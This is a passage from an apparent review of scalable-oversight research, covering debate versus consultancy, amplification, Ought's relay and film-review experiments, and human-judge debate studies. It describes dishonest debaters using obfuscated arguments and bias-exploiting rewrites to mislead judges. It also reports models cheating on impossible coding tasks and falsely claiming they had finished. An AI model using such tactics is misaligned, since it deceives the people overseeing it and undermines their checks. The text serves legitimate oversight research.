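In a small demonstration with 100 maths problems and one judge model, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the measure based on squared errors, which can't become infinite. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the unaided judge 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate's scores were about four or five times as high as consultancy's but only 11–15% higher than the unaided judge's, so reporting only the comparison with consultancy would make debate look much more helpful. When both debaters spoke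 at once, debate's scores correspond to an average probability of about 85% for the right answer, against 81% for the judge alone.

Researchers also disagree about which comparison is fair. In the post *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger argued that anyone studying debate should check that it beats open consultancy, which is simpler. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments replied in the comments that starting from an even split makes it easier to see how much the protocol contributes, because the judge gains nothing by deferring. This researcher thought open consultancy should instead be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

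Roger agreed that ordinary consultancy is useful for debugging debate, but he thought it was the wrong comparison for someone who wants to know how best to use an expert they don't trust. Both positions are reasonable, so careful readers can disagree about whether the same results show that debate helped.

### Simulated liars

Safety researchers worry most about a capable model that misleads its supervisor for reasons of its own. Experimenters can't count on finding one, so they usually instruct an ordinary model to argue for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark works only because current models will argue for either side when asked.

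Models may not lie very well on request. Developers had trained all the models that Kenton and colleagues used as debaters to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers. Carro and colleagues feared that models trained for truthfulness would drift towards agreement, so they told each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument. If debaters argue weakly for wrong answers, honest debaters win too easily and debate looks better than it is.

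*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) used debates about detective stories with known culprits. A model rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a cognitive bias, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies. Verdicts from 369 people shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

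A real manipulator might do better or worse. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure may exaggerate what these tricks usually achieve. But their debaters were not allowed to invent facts and used only four kinds of trick. A model that learned from thousands of verdicts might find others.

Researchers no longer need to simulate some kinds of deception. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Experiments could use behaviour like this instead of acted lies. But the developers could recognise the lies because they knew that the tasks were impossible, so these cases still require an answer key.

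### Parts that remain matters of judgement

Debate and amplification are meant to get around this difficulty by splitting an uncheckable question into parts that people can check. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues doubt that this is enough for some of the most important questions in AI safety. They consider a plan in which AI systems research how to align their successors, and people must then decide whether the evidence shows that the next model is safe.

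A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Supervision is difficult when human judgement on a fuzzy task is systematically wrong. Safety assessments involve many such tasks, because researchers cannot put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to test something safer and then judge how far the result applies.

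Splitting up the question doesn't remove that judgement. One part might be how much an experiment on a small model trained to misbehave reveals about a large new one. Experts can disagree about this, but existing protocols assume that one person can answer each part correctly. If the experts overrate the experiment, every safety assessment that relies on it may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps when each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

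Putting the answers back together is also difficult. Suppose that ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to deal with such shared errors.

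The experimenter's dilemma now applies to the parts as well as the whole, because testing whether judges get the parts right requires an answer key for questions on which experts disagree. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes, sandwiching and research completed after the model's training data ends, so that the experimenter knows how it turned out and the model doesn't. Completed research seems more promising because it contains real judgement calls, such as which of two ideas to pursue. But it includes only questions that somebody managed to answer, so it probably leaves out the disagreements that are hardest to resolve.

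The paper is also relevant to the underinvestment explanation, because it reports minimal progress on training AI systems to do such tasks reliably, "despite considerable effort". This doesn't necessarily contradict Irving's remark to 80,000 Hours that not much had been tried, but the paper puts more emphasis on the problem's difficulty than Irving did, and less on its neglect.

### Three replies

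Sandwiching was meant to make progress measurable despite this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) finds an early version of the idea in Irving and Askell's 2019 paper. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a method is measured by the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision. Researchers can repeat the test with stronger helpers, and a steady trend would be better evidence than one score.

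Any trend would still have to hold beyond the point where experts can check it, and early attempts to find one are not encouraging. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues plotted their truth-telling measure against the helpers' skill, using five set-ups from three AI models. The measure improved most steeply under their simplified version of RLHF, in which the judge hears one argument and asks no questions, and far less steeply under every version of debate. Five points are probably too few to establish a trend, but if this one were real, it would favour the method that scalable oversight is supposed to improve on.

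Other sciences also rely on stand-ins. Carmakers crash cars with dummies inside, and drug trials often measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. Some safety research does too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, and scored them on public benchmarks. For all ten, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had benchmarks, and they name scalable oversight, by contrast, as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

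Doctors trust blood pressure as a stand-in for stroke risk because other studies counted strokes. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where many believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. In oversight, the evidence that corrects a mistaken belief might be a dangerous model that a company has already released. This argument is strongest for catastrophic failures. In ordinary research, evidence does arrive, and experimenters could compare a judge's verdicts with what other laboratories find a year later.

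Theorists offer proofs as another kind of check. A proof can cover debaters far more capable than anyone an experimenter could test, and Resolution's founders argue that theory has more sources of ground truth. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the main results. A judge with limited computing power can use debate to check complex claims with much less effort than solving the problems alone would take. A newer protocol deals with arguments with an error hidden too deep for the honest side to find, the problem that Barnes's human debaters could not overcome. Under it, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, provided the argument meets a condition called stability.

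These proofs depend on assumptions that need testing. The judge must answer the small questions at the end of a debate correctly, and Kenton and colleagues note that the guarantees apply only once training has converged, when further training no longer changes how the debaters play. The proofs are still progress, because small questions are usually easier to score than large ones. An experimenter could test people on thousands of small questions and use the proof to work out what follows for the whole debate. The objection from Bowkis and colleagues still applies wherever the small questions are themselves fuzzy.

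### What the explanation predicts

If uncheckable outcomes are the main problem, results should stay ambiguous even when experiments are cheap and large. More data makes the score on the stand-in questions more precise, but doesn't show what that score means for questions nobody can check. If underinvestment is the main problem, large studies should give more conclusive results.

Experiments with AI judges are useful evidence here because they cost so little. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to AI models, and Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, but both got mixed results. Carro's team could not rule out that some of their judges had been too close in ability to the debaters, which is the kind of ambiguity that the checkability explanation predicts.

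However, these studies were smaller than they sound. Kenton and colleagues' calls covered nine sets of 128 questions, or 1,152 questions, and Carro and colleagues' debates covered 100 pairs of statements. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 1,150 independent judgments under each protocol are enough to detect a difference of five or six percentage points, but not a difference of two points. Someone who blames underinvestment could reasonably ask for experiments with more questions before giving up on experiments.

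The checkability explanation would be weaker if experiments with different handicaps began to agree, or if judges' scores on completed research predicted how well they did on questions settled later. Mixed results alone don't establish it, since they would also appear if the methods worked under some conditions and failed under others. Kenton and colleagues had usable answer keys for all nine tasks, so the uneven benefit they found may accurately reflect a method that helps only sometimes.

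## Weak methods as an explanation, and the amplification experiments

According to the method explanation, the mixed results reflect how well the methods work. In its strongest form, the explanation is that researchers have measured these methods well enough, and that the methods help little because a weak judge still has to do the judging. On this view, a protocol helps when a hard question happens to contain an easy one, such as whether a line appears in a story, and otherwise adds little. If so, larger studies will measure the same small gains more precisely, and better answer keys won't change them.

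A milder version of this explanation is that the methods may work, but early experiments tested them with helpers that were too weak. No AI model in 2018 could have split a question about economic policy into sensible parts, so researchers used puzzles instead of real questions, or people instead of models. Gains should grow as models improve if the milder view is right, and stay small if the strong view is right.

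Amplification is a good case for comparing these views. Its main assumption is that a person coordinating several limited workers can do better than one worker alone. Ought tested that assumption with human participants for about two years and then stopped.

### How amplification works

Amplification starts with a person and an untrained model. The person receives a question and writes subquestions that would help answer it. Copies of the model answer these, and the person combines their answers into a final one. The model then trains to give that final answer without the subquestions, and the person repeats the process with the improved model.

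The untrained model answers at random, so at first the person can answer only questions easy enough to do alone. The model learns to imitate those answers. The person can then delegate easy questions to the model and answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns in turn. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces the training data. If all goes well, the final model gives roughly the answer that a very large hierarchy of people would have reached, each doing one small job.

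Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a public transport system. A developer can't train a model on the results of such choices, because each result takes about ten years. The person therefore asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits into what similar projects cost and how this one differs.

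With some invented numbers, suppose the choice is between a ten-kilometre tram line and a bus route. One copy of the model reports that similar tram lines cost £50m per kilometre. Another reports that one of the ten kilometres needs a tunnel, at four times the usual cost. The estimate for the tram is

9 × £50m + 1 × £200m = £650m.

Other copies estimate that the bus route would cost £250m and that the tram would carry 20,000 more passengers a day. The person at the top knows nothing about tunnels, but can now decide whether those passengers are worth an extra £400m. This value judgement has no answer key, and the model is supposed to learn it from how the person combines the copies' answers.

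The example also shows how splitting can fail. The copy that estimated passenger numbers may have assumed a stop in the city centre that the tunnel makes impossible. The copy that costed the tunnel never saw that estimate. Both answers would then look reasonable even though the total was wrong.

Christiano and colleagues argued that splitting a task among copies of a model can be inefficient as long as it helps. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the model has something better than itself to imitate. They also pointed out that the copies have no careers to pursue or office politics to engage in, and can work one after another when a task can't be divided into parallel parts.

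### The 2018 test on puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the training procedure on five kinds of puzzle, including finding the shortest route through a network and working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions. A hand-written program, instead of a person, split the puzzles into smaller questions.

In one puzzle, the model gets a rule that maps each of 64 numbers to another, and must find where a number ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The program splits 12 applications into two lots of six, and each six into two lots of three, which need only three look-ups each. The model therefore learns to do two or three applications first, then four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on. At every stage it relies only on questions roughly half as large, which it has already learned to answer.

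The model learned all five kinds of puzzle almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of the program splitting a question, depending on the puzzle. This saving is important if the examples have to come from an expensive human expert.

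A model that learns from its own earlier answers might amplify its own mistakes, but that didn't happen in this experiment. However, each of these puzzles provably splits perfectly, and the program always split it correctly. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Ought studied that question.

### Ten minutes per programmer

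Ought called its subject factored cognition and described the aim as answering difficult questions by dividing the work among people who each see only a small piece and don't know the big picture (Ought, 2018). Its first large experiment ran from September to November 2018 and used a relay, an idea from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which programmers took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some code. Each programmer had ten minutes to work on a problem before passing the notes and code to the next. The chain ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website could confirm. One programmer alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

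The 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total, starting 40 problems and solving four. Even at 90 minutes per problem, solo programmers could have solved 32 in that time. But the average problem received only 72 minutes of work, so many chains ended before even a good method would have finished. Only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people.

How the players worked is more informative than their score. In one chain of 41 players, a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. Players made progress when someone before them had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that they could do without understanding the rest. They also began to invent ways of labelling notes so that others would know what to skip.

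Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient on such problems, but warned that they had made no rigorous comparison. One of the organisers later said the experiment was not very informative about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault. A relay is also an odd version of amplification, because each player received all the earlier players' work, whereas a worker in a hierarchy receives one self-contained subquestion.

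### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

In 2019 Ought built software for hierarchies and began asking people to check an expert's argument in pieces, rather than produce an answer in pieces. Checking is closer to what a supervisor of AI has to do. By October, more than 60 participants were contributing a total of over 150 hours a week.

Ought (2020) reported the main results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each participant saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the step's conclusion was to be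 true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought tried this with three versions of each argument.

| Version | What participants saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| One level | The claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Two levels | One step of a longer argument, about four steps in all | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

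Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The arguments therefore helped, and false claims were rarely accepted, but more than half of the true claims were rejected too. Ought did not find a clear difference between one level and two, which matters because amplification depends on adding levels.

Even these figures are probably too favourable. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought needed a rule for combining their estimates. It chose the rule after seeing the data, separately for each version, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. For the longer arguments, the chosen rule passed a step only if the estimate from nearly the most sceptical participant was above 23%. Three other comparisons of rules gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Choosing the rule afterwards can make even guesses look accurate. In the top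 row of the table, participants saw only the claim and were guessing, yet the best rule accepted two claims and both were true.

Ought then looked at individual mistakes, using one fixed rule. Nine false claims passed, and in eight of them participants had failed to notice missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

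Another claim was that a film was about high school activists. In two quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review makes clear that they are in their twenties, but that evidence is scattered through a text of up to 5,000 characters, and quotations were limited to about 200. This is the tunnel problem again, because the facts that would have corrected the worker's mistake were outside the worker's piece.

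Some of the failures had nothing to do with splitting. The rule rejected twelve true claims and passed nine false ones. In eight of these 21 errors, five among the rejected claims and three among the passed ones, it was unclear whether the claim was true or false. The texts were one-page film reviews, and an expert had read each one in full and chosen the claims freely, but the answer key was still doubtful in these cases. The checkability explanation therefore applies even to this modest experiment.

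Ought proposed remedies for most of these problems, including deeper arguments, rebuttals in the expert's own words and stricter checks on the claims, but it never published a test of them. Evans (2020) shared the experiments' results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, later asked there what had happened to the promised experiments and what that implied for methods of this kind, but got no reply on the forum.

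### From experiments to Elicit

The experiments had ended in late 2019, according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, and Ought had moved on to Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters. Ought (2020) explained the choice in October of that year. It argued that models trained to imitate people probably wouldn't far surpass them, and that training by trial and error needs quick feedback, which long-range forecasts don't provide. Surpassing human performance would probably require methods such as factored cognition or debate, which were still unproven. Ought considered forecasting useful in itself and a way to test these methods.

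Ought then found that forecasters often lacked good research rather than forecasting software, so Elicit became an assistant for finding and summarising scientific papers. In the question-and-answer session *AMA Ought* (2022), Ought's staff gave several reasons for building a product. Their approach relied on reasoning steps that people endorse, which are hard to develop without users who care about the answers. A product gave them better feedback than papers would, and they liked building things. They also wanted to show that a safer way of building AI could win users on its merits, so that others would copy it out of self-interest.

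Disappointment with the experiments is not among these reasons, and Ought did not abandon the idea. Elicit splits a question, such as whether a medical trial was double-blind, into smaller ones until a model only has to say whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. *Ought's theory of change* presents this as supervising the process of reasoning instead of its outcome. If people have checked that each part does its job, they have less need to trust a large model trained only to produce answers that raters like.

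By August 2022 more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month. Those are good numbers for a research tool, but they aren't a test of amplification. Although users can tell whether Elicit saves time, they usually can't tell whether it missed an important paper. Ought had not yet run a formal trial.

### Models as the workers

Replacing human workers with models makes experiments much cheaper and lets researchers directly test the milder version of the weak-methods explanation. Results improved as models did, but they started very low. In 2019, Ought had language models try to split up complex questions about facts on the web, and reached 30% accuracy.

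EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets. With one level of nesting, the model got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, it got 17% right in steps and 2% directly, so working in steps improved accuracy by a larger factor on the harder problems. But an answer is right only if every step is right. A worker who gets 90% of steps right will complete four steps without error 66% of the time, and forty steps about 1.5% of the time. Deep hierarchies therefore need either very reliable workers or some way to catch errors, and Ought's experiment suggests that people working on a single step are not good at catching them.

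OpenAI tried a more natural task in 2021, when it trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one remained. People could rate each piece quickly without having read the book, which is the main promise of amplification. Raters who had read the books found the results sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people. Summarising is also unusually easy to split into smaller tasks, because a book can be divided in page order.

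Ought's 2023 work on what it called iterated decomposition gave clearer gains. Researchers looked for the step where a model went wrong and split that step further. Accuracy was higher than in versions that split the task less, rising from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at judging how well participants kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about papers on language technology.

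These effects are much larger than any in the human experiments, and they support the milder view that earlier workers were too weak. An important limit is that the researchers used the right answers to find the faulty steps, and nobody would have those answers in the situation amplification is meant for. Better models also answer more questions directly, so splitting could become less necessary as it becomes more reliable.

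Elicit, which Ought incubated, is now an independent company, according to Ought's *Elicit*. In a June 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Elicit's founders still argued for supervising the process, and suggested that reasoning people can read may yet outperform reasoning in a model's internal numbers. If unreadable reasoning turns out to be more capable, a developer who insists on readable steps will be at a commercial disadvantage.

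### The argument from human organisations

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that none of this should have surprised anyone. Amplification imitates a system he calls an infinite bureaucracy, in which a person with a few minutes passes parts of a problem to subordinates with a few minutes each, who pass parts to theirs. He thinks most people who have worked in a large company would expect this to go badly. He labelled the essay a one-sided rant that didn't represent his considered view, but its argument is serious.

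Wentworth thinks bureaucracies fail mainly because it is hard to coordinate people and to define the boundaries between their jobs, even when nearly everyone is honestly trying to help. To him, the relay seemed to confirm this. A participant told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

Wentworth makes a similar case against optimism about sandwiching. A business owner who doesn't know the law may need a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know the business. He expects an owner who is also a lawyer to write a much better contract than the two of them together. For centuries, companies have had strong financial reasons to close this gap, but they have no general way to do it.

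Wentworth accepts that many problems split well, as production lines show, and he is more hopeful about mathematics. But every part of alignment would have to split, and one part that won't could make the plan fail. If a project has 200 parts and each has a 99% chance of splitting cleanly, the chance that they all do is only 13%.

Wei Dai replied that firms differ from amplification in two ways. Employees have different interests, even when they mean well, and they are expensive, so firms limit how many people they employ to coordinate others. Copies of one model could share a goal and cost little. He pointed out that in most economic theories of the firm, the inefficiencies come from conflicting interests and would largely disappear without them. If Wentworth thinks they would remain, he needs a theory of why.

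Wentworth answered that workers who agree on the goal still need to know what everyone else knows. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly weren't competing for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other and shared goals, but they didn't know how much a walk with a friend was worth to somebody else, so they spent hours each week negotiating what each could do. They then set a price of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and the negotiations nearly stopped.

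The house example supports Wentworth's point about information, but it also shows that a good rule can solve the problem with little effort. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a related point in reply. He said that elaborate procedures are expensive in a company because every employee has to learn them, whereas developers need to train a model only once for all its copies to know a procedure. Wentworth conceded this, and said that if better procedures will make amplification outperform human organisations, testing them on people should be a high priority.

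A further objection, harder to answer with procedures, comes from an engineer with long experience of ten-person design teams, who wrote that members had to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlapped. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change the software, which only someone who understood both could see. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each worked a tenth as long would have wrecked the project. Giving workers more time and context would help, but it would also make each worker's job harder to check, which removes part of the reason for splitting the work.

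Wentworth's argument justifies low expectations but isn't conclusive. The errors in Ought's film-review experiment fit it well, since participants lacked facts that other people had even though nobody was playing politics. The later results with models fit Shah's view better, because repeated work on the procedure produced large gains.

### Tests whose failure says little

Shah had predicted before the first relay that it would go badly. For one difficult Project Euler problem about cube numbers, he expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as he would alone, or over 250 hours of work from about 1,500 people. He remained fairly optimistic about amplification because he thought ten minutes was too short and larger hierarchies could use other strategies.

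In another forum exchange, a researcher said that Ought tended to choose tasks that would support a case for safety if people succeeded, such as solving the hardest exercises in a textbook they hadn't read. It did not look for tasks so easy that failure would rule out the method.

A small calculation shows the consequence. Suppose that someone gives amplification a 50% chance of being workable. If it is workable, an ambitious test on people has a 10% chance of success, and if it isn't, a 1% chance. Success would raise the 50% to

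0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%.

Failure would lower it only to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%.

Failure is much more likely than success on either assumption, so most such experiments will barely change anyone's view. Running them is a sensible way to look for a breakthrough, but it does little to show whether to give up. This approach also protects the method from criticism. Wentworth objected that almost any idea can survive if its supporters may say it will start working at a vastly larger scale.

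Ought's study of film reviews is less open to this complaint. The texts were short, and experts wrote the arguments, which had about four steps. A method meant to check the work of superhuman systems should be able to handle such arguments. The method failed to accept most true claims, so the study is better evidence against splitting than the relay is, at least for untrained people restricted to quotations.

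### Why the work faded

Lack of money is a poor explanation for why Ought stopped. Its largest grant, about half of its recorded funding, came in 2020, after the experiments had ended. Lack of money may better explain why nobody else took over. When asked in 2022 who was still working on factored cognition, Ought's staff could name only three interested researchers at other institutions, including Samuel Bowman.

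The method's own results probably did more to discourage people. Wentworth recalls asking Paul Christiano in 2019 what he would do if Ought's experiments failed. Christiano said he would return to more basic research, and Wentworth says he had done so by 2022. This is one person's recollection, and Christiano may have had other reasons. But if accuracy had risen with each added level in the experiments, it is hard to believe that both he and Ought would have stopped pursuing the question.

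The lack of good tests best explains the direction Ought took. Its staff wanted faster feedback than experiments could give them, and they could get it every day from a product. But this feedback only showed whether people found the product useful, so the original question went unanswered.

A repeat of the film-review study would now be affordable. By the sample-size formula used earlier, distinguishing 65% accuracy from 69% takes about 2,200 claims for each version of the argument. Ought had enough judgments at every step for only 49. At Ought's rate of judgments per argument, the one-level and two-level versions would need about 85,000 judgments in total, only slightly more than Carro and colleagues collected from AI judges. Writing 2,200 claims that are clearly true or clearly false would be harder, since Ought's experts had trouble writing 51.

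## Debate studies with human judges

In Ought's film-review study, the expert who opposed a claim could reply only with quotations, and participants accepted several false claims because they failed to notice missing evidence. In a debate, the opponent can say that evidence is missing. Researchers have tested debate with human judges at least eight times since 2019, and the results range from slight harm to a gain of 28 percentage points. Much of this variation arises because the teams compared debate with different baselines.

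### The rules, and why truth should win

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which two debaters each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. A developer would train a model by having it debate copies of itself. The trained model could then answer questions without a debate, because a model that expects a strong opponent should open with the answer it can best defend.

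"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Bob's first statement would choose Bali without having thought about passports, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would choose Alaska without knowing about the express service. The debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind.

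This exchange leaves out nearly everything about Alaska and Bali, but it is still good evidence if both debaters play well. Each will have used its strongest point, and if that point fails, its weaker ones would have failed too. Similarly, a novice can't evaluate a professional's move in the board game Go, but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach. Suppose the judge is a program H that can do only quick checks, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer the class of questions called P. If an adviser can show it a statement x, it can also confirm any answer that has a short proof, which gives the class NP. With an opponent who may reply with any statement y, Alice is sure to win on question q only if

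there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where 1 means that the judge sides with her. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time.

For example, Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob chooses again. After about 40 rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime, instead of examining a trillion numbers.

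This works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. Human judges must also follow the exchange and give up false beliefs. Irving and colleagues worried that people might just believe what they want to hear.

In the original game, nobody has to lie, and both debaters may give the same answer. Most experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer, on the reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, a model trained to win will be honest. The liar must also commit to one answer at the start, which helps the honest side. In a small test in 2018, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image-recognition program acting as the judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of games against liars who had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% against liars who could change their answer.

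### Errors that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes's debates about physics problems at OpenAI were designed to find weaknesses, so they produced no accuracy figure to compare with later ones. Barnes and Christiano described their progress in a February 2020 post, and a December 2020 post explained the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had stalled the work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites both posts.

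In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater gives a long chain of plausible steps that leads to a false conclusion, and neither debater can tell which step is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps from solving the problem another way, but can't show the judge where the argument fails. Insisting that there must be an error somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would hear the same exchange in both cases.

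In the prime-number game, this happens if Bob knows that the total is wrong but can't count the primes in either half. He then has to guess which half is wrong, which makes refuting the false total much harder than stating it. If only one half is wrong each time, his chance of following the error through all 40 rounds is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

The 2018 proof avoids the difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. Dealing with obfuscated arguments required a further protocol, which works only for stable arguments. None of the human studies below used any of these protocols.

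### Two null results

Samuel Bowman's group at New York University took a more statistical approach and first tested debates of a single exchange. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), the group hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of $0.10 if the answer was right and $0.50 if it was wrong.

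The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had 90 seconds for each question. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations the writers had picked, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. On the remaining questions, adding the arguments lowered accuracy by three to five percentage points.

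The format is a more likely explanation for this null result than a small sample. The writers never saw each other's arguments, so neither could refute the other. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of workers reported that they had come to distrust the arguments and ignore them. The released data cover 1,472 questions, and three workers judged each one. If every question ran in all three conditions, that makes about 4,400 verdicts per condition. The smallest detectable difference would then be roughly three points, or somewhat larger because each worker judged many questions.

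In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the group therefore added a rebuttal to each argument. They hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a trial, and allowed them up to five minutes per verdict. When judges saw the story and the quotations but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and when the researchers changed the payments to reward caution, arguments no longer increased the share of wrong answers.

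In both studies, judges who saw no arguments still had quotations from both sides and some time to read the story. The researchers therefore measured what arguments add to evidence, and they found no benefit. Later teams didn't let judges read the story, and compared judges who saw a debate with judges who had evidence from only one side or no evidence.

### University debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let debates run for as long as the judge wanted. Their 19 participants acted as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debating team, and six were members of the research team. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. At the end the judge received a score of

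log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge had asked for. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1.

Judges chose the right answer in 130 of 154 debates (84%) and in 71 of 96 consultancies (74%). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the two protocols were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time. But the result is narrow, because one more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised p to about 0.06.

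Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0. Debate with human debaters was the only condition in which the average judge scored better than −1, the score for answering 50% every time.

The wrong verdicts suggest why debate helped. In 13 of the 25 wrong consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a lying consultant. In a debate, an opponent has an incentive to supply that evidence. In 11 of the 24 wrong debates, the honest debater overlooked something useful, and in six the judge stopped after one round. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters and more patient judges to reduce these errors, but they acknowledge that liars would improve too.

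The comparison between debate and consultancy was not entirely fair. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June. Judges may have been more experienced by then, which would have favoured consultancy. However, the group of debaters also changed over those months.

The team also used GPT-4 as the debater and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

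### Debaters selected to persuade

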